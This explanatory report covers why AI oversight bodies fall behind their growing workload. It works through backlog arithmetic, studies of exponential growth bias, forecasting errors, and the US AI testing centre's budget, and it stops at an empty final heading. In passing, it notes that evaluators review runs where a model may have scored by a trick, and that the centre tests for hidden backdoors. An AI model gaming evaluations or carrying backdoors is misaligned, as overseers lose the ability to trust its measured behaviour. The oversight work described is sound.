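# Why AI oversight capacity keeps lagging the growth it was built to handle

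## What oversight capacity is and how a backlog forms

AI oversight means finding out what AI systems can do, what harm they cause in use, and whether the companies behind them follow the rules. Government institutes and regulators do much of this work, and nonprofit research groups and commercial auditors do some of the rest. Many of these bodies are only a few years old, and several found soon after opening that they had too few people, too little money or too little expertise for their workload.

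AI oversight involves four kinds of work. Testing means running evaluations, which are structured trials of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs them before and after a model's release, in areas that include cyber security, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Incident reporting means receiving, sorting and recording accounts of things that went wrong. Auditing means examining a system already in use, such as hiring software, against a standard that a law or a client has set. Enforcement begins when somebody may have broken a rule and ends with an order, a fine, a court case or a decision to drop the matter.

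Oversight capacity is the amount of oversight work a body can complete in a period, given its staff, money, tools, access and legal powers. A well-funded testing institute without access to a model has no capacity to test it. Workload is the number of tasks that arrive in the period multiplied by the effort each one takes. Backlog is the tasks that have arrived but are not yet done. Coverage is the share of the systems, reports or models in scope that somebody examines.

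It is easy to overlook that workload depends on how long each evaluation takes as well as on how many there are. METR is a US nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what one evaluation involves. Staff set up access to the model and try it on a small set of tasks to choose the software that lets it use tools. Then they launch about 1,000 runs on a larger set, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have gained its score by a trick, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. If it took four, METR's workload would at least double even if the number of models stayed the same.

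### A worked example

Suppose an office can handle 120 cases a year and receives 100 in its first year. Arrivals then double every year, a doubling time of one year. The managers add capacity for 40 more cases each year. They are forecasting by linear extrapolation, which adds the same absolute amount every period.

| Year | Arrivals | Capacity | Left undone that year | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
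| 0 | 100 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| 3 | 800 | 240 | 560 | 800 |

Each year's backlog is the previous year's backlog plus arrivals minus capacity, and it cannot fall below zero. The 20 spare places in year 0 are lost because nobody can work on cases that have not arrived.

In year 0 the office looks overstaffed, with a sixth of its capacity idle, and a budget official could use that figure to argue for a cut. Year 1 looks hardly worse, because only 40 cases are waiting and capacity is due to grow by 40 places the next year. By year 3, 800 cases are waiting, which would take three years and four months to clear even if no new cases arrived. The managers doubled capacity over those three years, but arrivals rose eightfold.

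More starting capacity would have helped but not prevented a backlog. If the office had opened with room for 240 cases and added the same 40 a year, it would have had no backlog in years 0 and 1, but 520 cases waiting at the end of year 3. The backlog forms because capacity grows by only a fixed amount each year. The backlog is the same whether managers choose that fixed amount because the budget allows no more or because, like most people, they underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage, which psychologists call exponential growth bias.

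Lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and having it at work, makes the backlog worse. It includes the time needed to get funding and to hire and train people. Suppose managers see 40 cases waiting at the end of year 1 and decide to build enough capacity for that year's 200 arrivals, which takes twelve months. The new staff are ready for year 3, when 800 cases arrive.

### What each kind of work depends on

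In the example, arrivals double every year. In a real office, their growth depends on the kind of oversight. The amount of model testing depends on the number of releases and the depth of each test. The number of incident reports depends on how much people use the models. Auditing work depends on the number of systems in operation, and thousands of systems may use the same model. Enforcement work depends on how many companies a law covers and how many complaints come in, so it can jump on the day a law takes effect and then hardly change.

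Better models do not necessarily lead to fewer reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies reported incidents, shows that a falling share come from systems too weak or unreliable for their job, while a rising share are caused on purpose. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all reports. We would expect this pattern if reports follow the spread of cheap, usable tools.

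To predict how fast its workload will grow, an office therefore needs the growth rate of whatever drives that workload. These rates differ widely, so knowing that "AI is growing exponentially" is not enough.

### How fast the drivers grow

Growth in use is the simplest to follow. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the chatbot was on track for 700 million weekly users, four times as many as a year earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025). By late February 2026 it had about 900 million (eWEEK, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, 2026). On 29 September the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported OpenAI's newest figure, 1.2 billion (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). Growth had therefore slowed to about 60% a year, after a year in which the number had quadrupled. OpenAI had expected faster growth, hoping for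 a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it got there about seven months late (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). An oversight office that staffed itself according to that forecast would have hired too early.

Revenue has grown much faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue is clearly rising, but the exact amounts are uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that OpenAI's figure was $50 billion, not the widely reported $70 billion. The combined total also mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic books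 the whole sale when a customer buys through a cloud provider, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Growth can also pause. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Revenue does not itself create cases for an oversight office, and is at best a rough sign of how heavily paying customers use the models.

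Frontier model releases are harder to count because someone has to decide which models are at the frontier and whether a variant is a new model. METR's log of its measurements gives a rough count. From March to July 2025, it lists six named models and a group of Qwen models from China. In the ten months from August 2025 to May 2026, METR added 14 more and named another three that it had not measured. That is roughly one and a half models a month throughout, with no sign of doubling. But the log mostly reflects what METR had time to measure. A tester at full capacity will report a steady number of models however many are released, so the log gives a minimum number of releases and is weak evidence of how fast that number is growing.

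The length of the tasks that models complete is, together with revenue, the fastest-growing driver, and the one researchers have argued about most. METR measures it with tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times of this kind, it uses experts' estimates or the times people needed when they checked the task for quality. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. After METR (2026) revised the measure in January, the horizon's doubling time was 196.5 days measured from 2019 and 130.8 days measured from 2023.

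A planner can rely more on the doubling time than on the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Single measurements are also noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

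Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the METR trend in task length overstates what models can do in real work. At 80% success, extrapolating the trend gives tasks 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models manage in the company's own research work, and 41 times longer than the corresponding figure at Google. METR partly agrees, since its tasks are tidier than real jobs. The objection is serious for anyone forecasting AI's effect on employment, but it matters less to a testing office, which has to build tests hard enough for the models it receives. The trend still increases the work of testing, because a test task that is twice as long takes roughly twice as many paid hours if people attempt it rather than just estimate its length.

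Counts of AI incidents grow about as fast as AI use. The public AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A separate monthly count by the OECD reached 435 at the start of 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database's editors added 148 entries from May to July, a pace of nearly 600 a year, though additions depend on how many hours the editors work as well as on how many incidents occur. Past totals also change because editors keep adding incidents to earlier years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes about its own chart.

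Put on one scale, the figures look like this:

| Driver | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 700 million to 1.2 billion, August 2025 to September 2026 | about 18 months |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $30 billion to $105 billion, January to August 2026 | between 4 and 5 months |
| Frontier models in METR's log | about 1.5 a month, March 2025 to May 2026 | none visible |
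| Length of tasks at 50% success | METR's trend from 2023, as of January 2026 | a little over 4 months |
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 to 362, 2024 to 2025 | about 19 months |

A reporting office that planned by the trend in task length would prepare for nearly seven times as many reports within a year, but the database's total rose by about half. A testing office could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude from the flat row for releases that it can keep its present size.

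The user count is probably the most dependable trend of the five, because one company keeps counting the same thing. The doubling time for task length has also held up under reanalysis, but METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. None of the five measures the number of AI systems in operation, which an auditing office would need to know.

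### Shortfalls that leave no queue

An office that cannot keep up can still stop its queue from growing. In year 3 of the example, with 800 arrivals and room for 240, the managers could give every case 30% of the usual time, or they could review 240 cases in full and close the other 560 unread. Either way, their annual report would show no new backlog, although the shortage would be just as large. Most real offices would mix these responses through triage, deciding which tasks get full attention, which get a quick look and which get none.

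The queue is the only one of the three outcomes that is easy to count. An outsider would have to know how long each case took and how long a proper check takes to notice thinner checks. A check can also become thinner without anyone cutting its hours. A tester may spend as much time as last year running the same tasks on every new model, but once the models solve nearly all of the tasks, the tester can no longer use the results to distinguish between strong models.

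Cases that nobody opens are even harder for outsiders to see, because they need a list of everything that was in scope. METR is unusually open about its gaps. Its staff write that "comprehensive coverage is not something we can promise" and name Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. No such list can exist for incidents. The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth, 2026, in TIME), so a harm that no journalist wrote about never becomes a case there or adds to the backlog.

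## How people and planners misjudge growth

In the worked example, arrivals doubled every year while the managers kept adding 40 places. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1970s, mostly with students, households and paid online volunteers. Professional forecasters have a more mixed record. They have underestimated solar power, but have also started nuclear plants for demand that never came.

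### Number series, loans and savings

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias, in which they asked people to continue series that grew by a constant factor. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example of such a series, an index that rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to find that number hard to believe, much harder than the matching prediction for an index that starts at 22,026 and shrinks to 3.

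According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants correctly applied a constant growth factor rather than simply drawing a straight line, but their factor was far too small. If the true factor is e^b, people behaved as if it were αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. For the index above, b is 1, so someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by about 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and would predict about 400 for 1980. Giving people more data points did not improve their predictions.

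*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. But economists have also found the same bias with quite different methods, so the case for it no longer depends on the number series.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) measured the bias in American households by how far they erred on a question about a loan's interest rate in the 1977 and 1983 Surveys of Consumer Finances. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics. Their companion paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, reports that the typical consumer, given repayments that implied a 50% annual rate, guessed about thirty percentage points too low.

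That is a correlation, and the measure behind it is weak. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that the survey had only one question, offered no payment for a correct answer, and required several steps of arithmetic. A respondent who just had a wrong idea of what loans usually cost would also look biased. They therefore asked a representative sample of Americans ten questions about the value of financial assets and paid them for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends.

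From the answers Levy and Tasoff estimated a number α for each person (unrelated to the α above). Someone with an α of 1 compounds correctly, and someone with an α of 0 ignores compounding and adds the same amount every period. For a quantity that grows at a constant rate i over T periods, the person believes that it will multiply by

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT.

About a third of the sample had an α of 0. The median was 0.6, and 96% of people were below 1. The table applies the formula to an office that receives 100 cases a year, with arrivals doubling annually. (This is only an illustration, since the experiment was about money.)

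| Expected arrivals | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, α = 1 | 200 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Median participant, α = 0.6 | 200 | 530 | about 1,920 |
| Fully biased, α = 0 | 200 | 400 | 700 |

All three get the first year right because nothing has compounded yet. In the experiment, three-quarters of participants were also exactly correct about a single period. So an office that could hire instantly and revised its forecast every year would not be affected by this form of the bias. The bias starts to matter when the lead time forces the office to plan two or more periods ahead.

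### Ways of presenting growth that reduce the error

The pandemic gave researchers a reason to look for remedies. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an online experiment run in March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed. The participants were 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They read about a country with 974 infections and answered without a calculator. Schonger and Sele randomly varied whether the text gave a daily growth rate or the equivalent doubling time, and whether students had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days or the time until there were a million cases.

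| Question | How the text described growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days | 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases after 30 days | doubles every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Days until 1 million cases | 26% a day | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Days until 1 million cases | doubles every 3 days | 30 | 30 | 21% |

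The doubling time probably helps because it lets people count doublings. At one doubling every three days, thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply a number by 1,024. It is less clear why the question about time is so much easier. Some people may have answered it correctly only because 30 days is a natural guess. But when the disease doubled every eight days, the median answer was 80 days, which was also correct and which few people would guess by luck.

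The students also estimated how much protective measures would achieve by slowing the spread from the faster rate to the slower one. The correct answer was about 985,000 cases avoided, or about 50 days gained. The median estimate of cases avoided was 8,600 among students who saw growth rates and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. Their median estimates of time gained were much closer, at 60 and 50 days respectively. An office that wants money for extra staff could therefore present its forecast in terms of time, since "We will run out of capacity in fifteen months" is likely to be easier to judge than a forecast of cases for 2029.

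Breaking the forecast into steps also works. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies conducted with American online workers in the same month. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In the second, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days corrected part of the error. In the third, all participants learned the current count and the doubling time, then estimated the count 15 days ahead. Those who first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final count. They were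 also more willing to support a lockdown.

Graphs are less reliable. Levy and Tasoff found that a graphical aid made no difference. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, compared graphs on an ordinary scale and a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. According to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, people predicted exponential growth badly from the ordinary scale and made more mistakes in describing the logarithmic one. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems. Other attempts to teach people to avoid the bias have had mixed results, and Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about it still underestimated growth drastically.

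### From lay samples to planners

None of these participants was planning anything, and Schonger and Sele deliberately measured intuition. Professional planners have spreadsheets, colleagues and weeks to think, so the students' median error should not be used to estimate a budget officer's.

Some evidence suggests that expertise does not remove the bias. Levy and Tasoff's participants had tools, time and a financial reason to be right, and their accuracy was unrelated to their education. The review protocol *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the bias in people with advanced mathematical training. Lammers and colleagues cite work in which people who knew least about exponential growth were especially confident in their wrong forecasts. But nobody in these experiments forecast their own workload from their own records, so the size of a professional's error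 is unknown.

A spreadsheet compounds growth correctly once someone enters a rate. If the bias affects professional plans, it probably does so before that step, when a planner decides that 40 extra places a year sounds generous, or afterwards, when a minister or budget committee judges the request by intuition. The comparison of the cases considers whether this happened in the offices this reference describes.

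A more basic difference is that planners have to decide for themselves whether growth will continue, whereas Schonger and Sele told their students how fast the disease would spread, and Levy and Tasoff's participants knew the interest rates. Planners can calculate compound growth correctly and still forecast far too much or too little of it.

### Solar power and the shape of an S-curve

Most technologies spread along an S-curve. Growth is close to exponential at first, slows as the technology reaches more of its possible users, and stops near a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate, y the current level and K the ceiling.

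The ceiling is hard to see in advance because, under this formula, a technology that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its initial rate. With ordinary noise in the data, a forecaster can hardly tell that from growth with no ceiling, and very different ceilings will fit the early years about equally well.

The errors also tend to be underestimates. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, found that standard methods of fitting the curve put the ceiling too low on average, and that this can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. Wagenvoort also writes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions, including solar. A forecaster who understands exponential growth and fits an S-curve to avoid naive extrapolation can therefore still forecast too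 low, purely because of statistical bias in the fit.

Wagenvoort then built a forecasting method from 120 historical growth trajectories. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours (80 trillion kilowatt-hours) a year, roughly as much useful energy as the world consumes today. That is higher than nearly all the scenarios in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth assessment, and higher than the International Energy Agency's scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050.

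The gap does not prove the official projections wrong, because they explore what policy could achieve rather than forecast what will happen, and 2050 is a long way off. Wagenvoort's 90% interval runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, a 36-fold range. The method also doesn't raise every estimate. For wind, it gives about 5 petawatt-hours, less than many of the official scenarios. But if even a careful forecast of a well-measured technology can have a 36-fold range, an oversight office should not expect to know where AI growth will level off.

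### Nuclear plants and internet traffic

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public utility in the American Northwest, made the opposite mistake. Stephen Bessasparis, an energy consultant, describes the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. The region's electricity demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades, helped by abundant hydropower. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters extended the trend and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. At 7% a year, demand doubles in about ten years, so the region seemed to need a second power system as large as the first within a decade, and the utility began building five nuclear plants.

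Then the energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend. The utility finished only one of the five plants, and in July 1983 it announced it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, the largest municipal bond default in US history. Some customers still pay for the unfinished reactors through their electricity bills.

Bessasparis blames the forecast for only part of the disaster and does not think the forecasters reasoned badly. They had twenty years of steady growth as evidence, which is much more than most planners have. But a nuclear plant takes so long to build that the utility had to commit well before it could see whether the trend would hold.

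The internet forecasts of the late 1990s rested on much thinner evidence. Executives, regulators and investors repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, a paper from AT&T's research laboratories, shows that American backbone traffic had roughly doubled each year, except during a brief spurt in 1995 and 1996, when it did grow at the faster rate. People mistook the spurt for the trend and kept repeating the faster rate for years.

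People could have caught the mistake with simple arithmetic. Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold a year, or almost 17 million times between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, when its public funder still measured traffic closely. At that growth rate, Odlyzko calculates, each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could transmit at best 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Doubling every year would have multiplied traffic by 64 over the same six years.

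Odlyzko blames the myth for poor planning and thinks it helped to inflate the bubble in optical networking shares. But even the true rate, with traffic doubling annually, was too fast for the industry's practice of buying capacity on undersea cables under 25-year contracts. Within three years, a buyer would need almost ten times as much capacity, and the old link would not be worth the trouble of keeping. Odlyzko advised companies to assume such a contract would be useful for about three years.

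Utilities can now overestimate demand from data centres because they base their forecasts partly on applications to connect to the grid, and some developers apply in several places for a single project. After AEP Ohio imposed extra requirements on data centre applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. A planner who had treated the original queue as future demand would have planned for more than twice what applicants were serious about.

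### Stranded reactors and spare staff

Planning for exponential growth to continue is risky because growth can slow after the money is spent. The reactors are an extreme case, since a half-built reactor has no other use. Staff are more flexible: if an office hires twenty people to sort incident reports and the reports stop multiplying, it can move some of the staff to audits, let temporary contracts run out, or have the staff examine each report more thoroughly.

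How much this helps depends on what the office has bought. A specialist in biological risks cannot simply start auditing hiring software, and a law that funds one kind of work may forbid an agency to spend the money on another. Long leases and computing contracts are more like the reactors than the staff. A good set of test tasks can also lose its value quickly, though usually because models have improved faster than expected.

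Hiring people also takes less time than building power plants, but this helps less when the workload grows faster. The risk of overbuilding depends on how many times the workload is likely to double before the new capacity is ready. Demand that grows 7% a year multiplies by 3.9 in twenty years, while a workload that doubles every year multiplies by 4 in two. An office that hires two years ahead for annual doubling is therefore relying on its trend as much as a utility that builds twenty years ahead for 7% growth. If growth stops on the day the office decides, it will have four times the capacity it needs, though it can undo more of the mistake than the utility can. Deciding how large an office should be involves weighing that risk against the risk of having too few people.

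### How AI forecasters have done

Most of the recent errors about AI itself have been underestimates. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd, who was more bullish than most.

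| What was to happen | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, as METR measures it | most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
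| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The revenue forecast still missed, even using the lower, corrected figure for OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate was around $65 billion in September, for a combined total of about $115 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may well prove too high.

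The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

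Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have worked well. OpenAI, for example, was late to reach a billion weekly users. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many readers thought extreme, was also too fast overall, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. However, its revenue figure for the largest AI company in September 2026, $38 billion, was well below what Anthropic actually earned.

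Todd gives two main reasons for the errors in the personal forecasts. First, Todd had not fully grasped that under steady proportional growth, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, which is close to what the psychologists found. The second reason is more defensible. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

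Internet forecasters faced the same choice in 1996, when growth had also just sped up, and those who assumed the faster rate would last were wrong. Todd hedged against that mistake and was wrong too. The two cases give no rule for telling a spurt from a lasting change, but they are a good reason to check forecasts often and avoid commitments that run longer than the evidence supports.

"Almost everyone" is also a little strong. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed another set of predictions in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, more than Todd expected by the end of 2026, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where models scored 82% against a forecast of 62%. Epoch AI judged the 60% forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, fairly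 close, but later corrected the result upwards to 72.6%, which makes the forecast a second clear underestimate.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The share of work done with AI help was about 40% above their forecast. Todd's benchmark forecasts missed by much more: the FrontierMath score was nearly three times as high as predicted, with months left in the forecast period. On this record, an office that receives incident reports, which roughly follow use, has an easier forecasting job than one that must build tests for the next model.

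## The US government's AI testing centre and its search for experts

The US government's centre for testing AI models has had three names in three years, but its budget has stayed roughly the same. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus more towards national security and foreign models. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

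Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre's third name matches that wording. The centre's duties have changed more than its name suggests, while its funding has changed less.

### More duties on a flat budget

The centre's main job is to test models from companies that volunteer, since no law requires them to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that government staff can test models before and after release, partly in classified facilities. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what a model could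 do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or between one and two a month since it opened. That total is a poor measure of how much work the staff did, because it counts a quick check of one risk the same as a long study of several.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre many jobs besides testing, such as writing standards, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models and bringing AI experts into government. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the grant-services company Granted AI, puts the number of federal taskings at 17. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has published the most detailed estimate of the centre's costs, points out that the plan says what agencies "should" do and does not bind them. If the centre skips a tasking, it misses no legal deadline and no backlog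 appears.

| Fiscal year (starts the previous October) | Funding | New work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2025 | $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan | Foreign models and national security; the AI Action Plan |
| 2026 | up to $10 million, plus about $5 million of the loan | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; standards for AI agents |
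| 2027 | undecided (the administration asked for $28 million) | Tracking AI that does AI research, if a House bill passes |

The $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, and covers only 2025 and 2026. It raised the centre's money for 2026 by half. Congress capped the centre's regular appropriation for that year, giving it "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NIST as a whole had $55 million for AI work that year, according to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, so the testing centre received less than a fifth of it.

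Headcount is harder to establish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre's British counterpart has more than three times as many staff, and the Associated Press calls the American centre "tiny". The centre's budget and the Institute for Progress's cost calculations allow a rough estimate of its staff numbers.

### What $84 million would buy

The institute asked how much the centre would need for the work in the AI Action Plan. It talked to people at leading evaluation organisations, compared staffing at similar bodies and priced two versions. A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests, write baseline standards and leave many secondary tasks undone. An equipped centre, at $84 million, could do everything on the list. The larger budget divides into four kinds of work:

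| Work | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |

These come to $52 million. The other $32 million pays for leadership and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

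The cost per employee matters most. The institute starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal costs, for a total of about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10% to the staff bill for other overheads, then adds 10% of the resulting total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. Each dollar spent on staff therefore requires a total budget of about $1.30 (1.1 × 1.18).

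Working backwards from the totals gives the following, in millions of dollars:

| | 2026 funding | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 26 | 84 |
| Staff | 11.6 | 20.0 | 64.7 |
| Other overheads | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Computing | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| People at $350,000 each | about 33 | about 57 | about 185 |

The figure of 33 is an estimate of how many staff the centre could afford on these assumptions, not its actual headcount. The institute acknowledges that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

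The computing estimate is the weakest part of the calculation because the institute ties it to payroll. The bill actually depends on how many models the centre tests, how many attempts each model gets and how long each attempt runs. If the cost of running tests doubled every year, the $5.7 million would have to grow to about $46 million in three years, even if the centre added no staff.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an earlier memo from the Federation of American Scientists (about mid-2025), treats computing differently. It proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $67 million to $155 million a year. The institute's $84 million falls within that range. But the memo adds $155 million to $275 million for setup, including a computing facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by foreign governments.

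The facility would let the centre hold a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole them could run the model. Some tests need the weights, and some involve secrets such as nuclear weapons design. The facility would have only 128 to 512 chips, so most of the difficulty is security. In the memo's timetable, construction would begin after a year of preparation, and the enlarged centre would be fully working after 18 months at the earliest. A workload that doubled annually would be 2.8 times as large by then.

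The two estimates differ mainly in the access they assume testers need. A centre can manage on roughly the institute's budget if it tests models through the companies' own systems, but not if it has to examine the most dangerous models independently.

### Do tests last for years?

The institute expects most of the centre's early technical work to go into building tests. Once built, they "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the centre could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

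This looks much too optimistic for tests that measure how capable a model is. The best score on FrontierMath more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, which left almost no room for the test to distinguish between the strongest models.

Some tests should last longer. Officials can put similar questions to each new version of a Chinese model to check whether it repeats state propaganda. A test with a fixed danger threshold also stays useful for weaker models after the strongest have passed it, especially models whose weights anyone can download. But for two of the centre's other subjects, backdoors and resistance to deliberate attack, the institute says that building good tests is still an open research problem, so engineers seem unlikely to finish that work in a first wave and move on.

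The assumption barely changes the $84 million, because the budget already pays separately for people who build tests and people who run them. But in later years, if the builders have to keep replacing worn-out tests, they won't be free to help run them when more models arrive, and the centre will have to hire more people. The institute's figure is better read as the cost of catching up with the duties of July 2025 than as a budget for 2028.

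### The 2027 request and what Congress has granted

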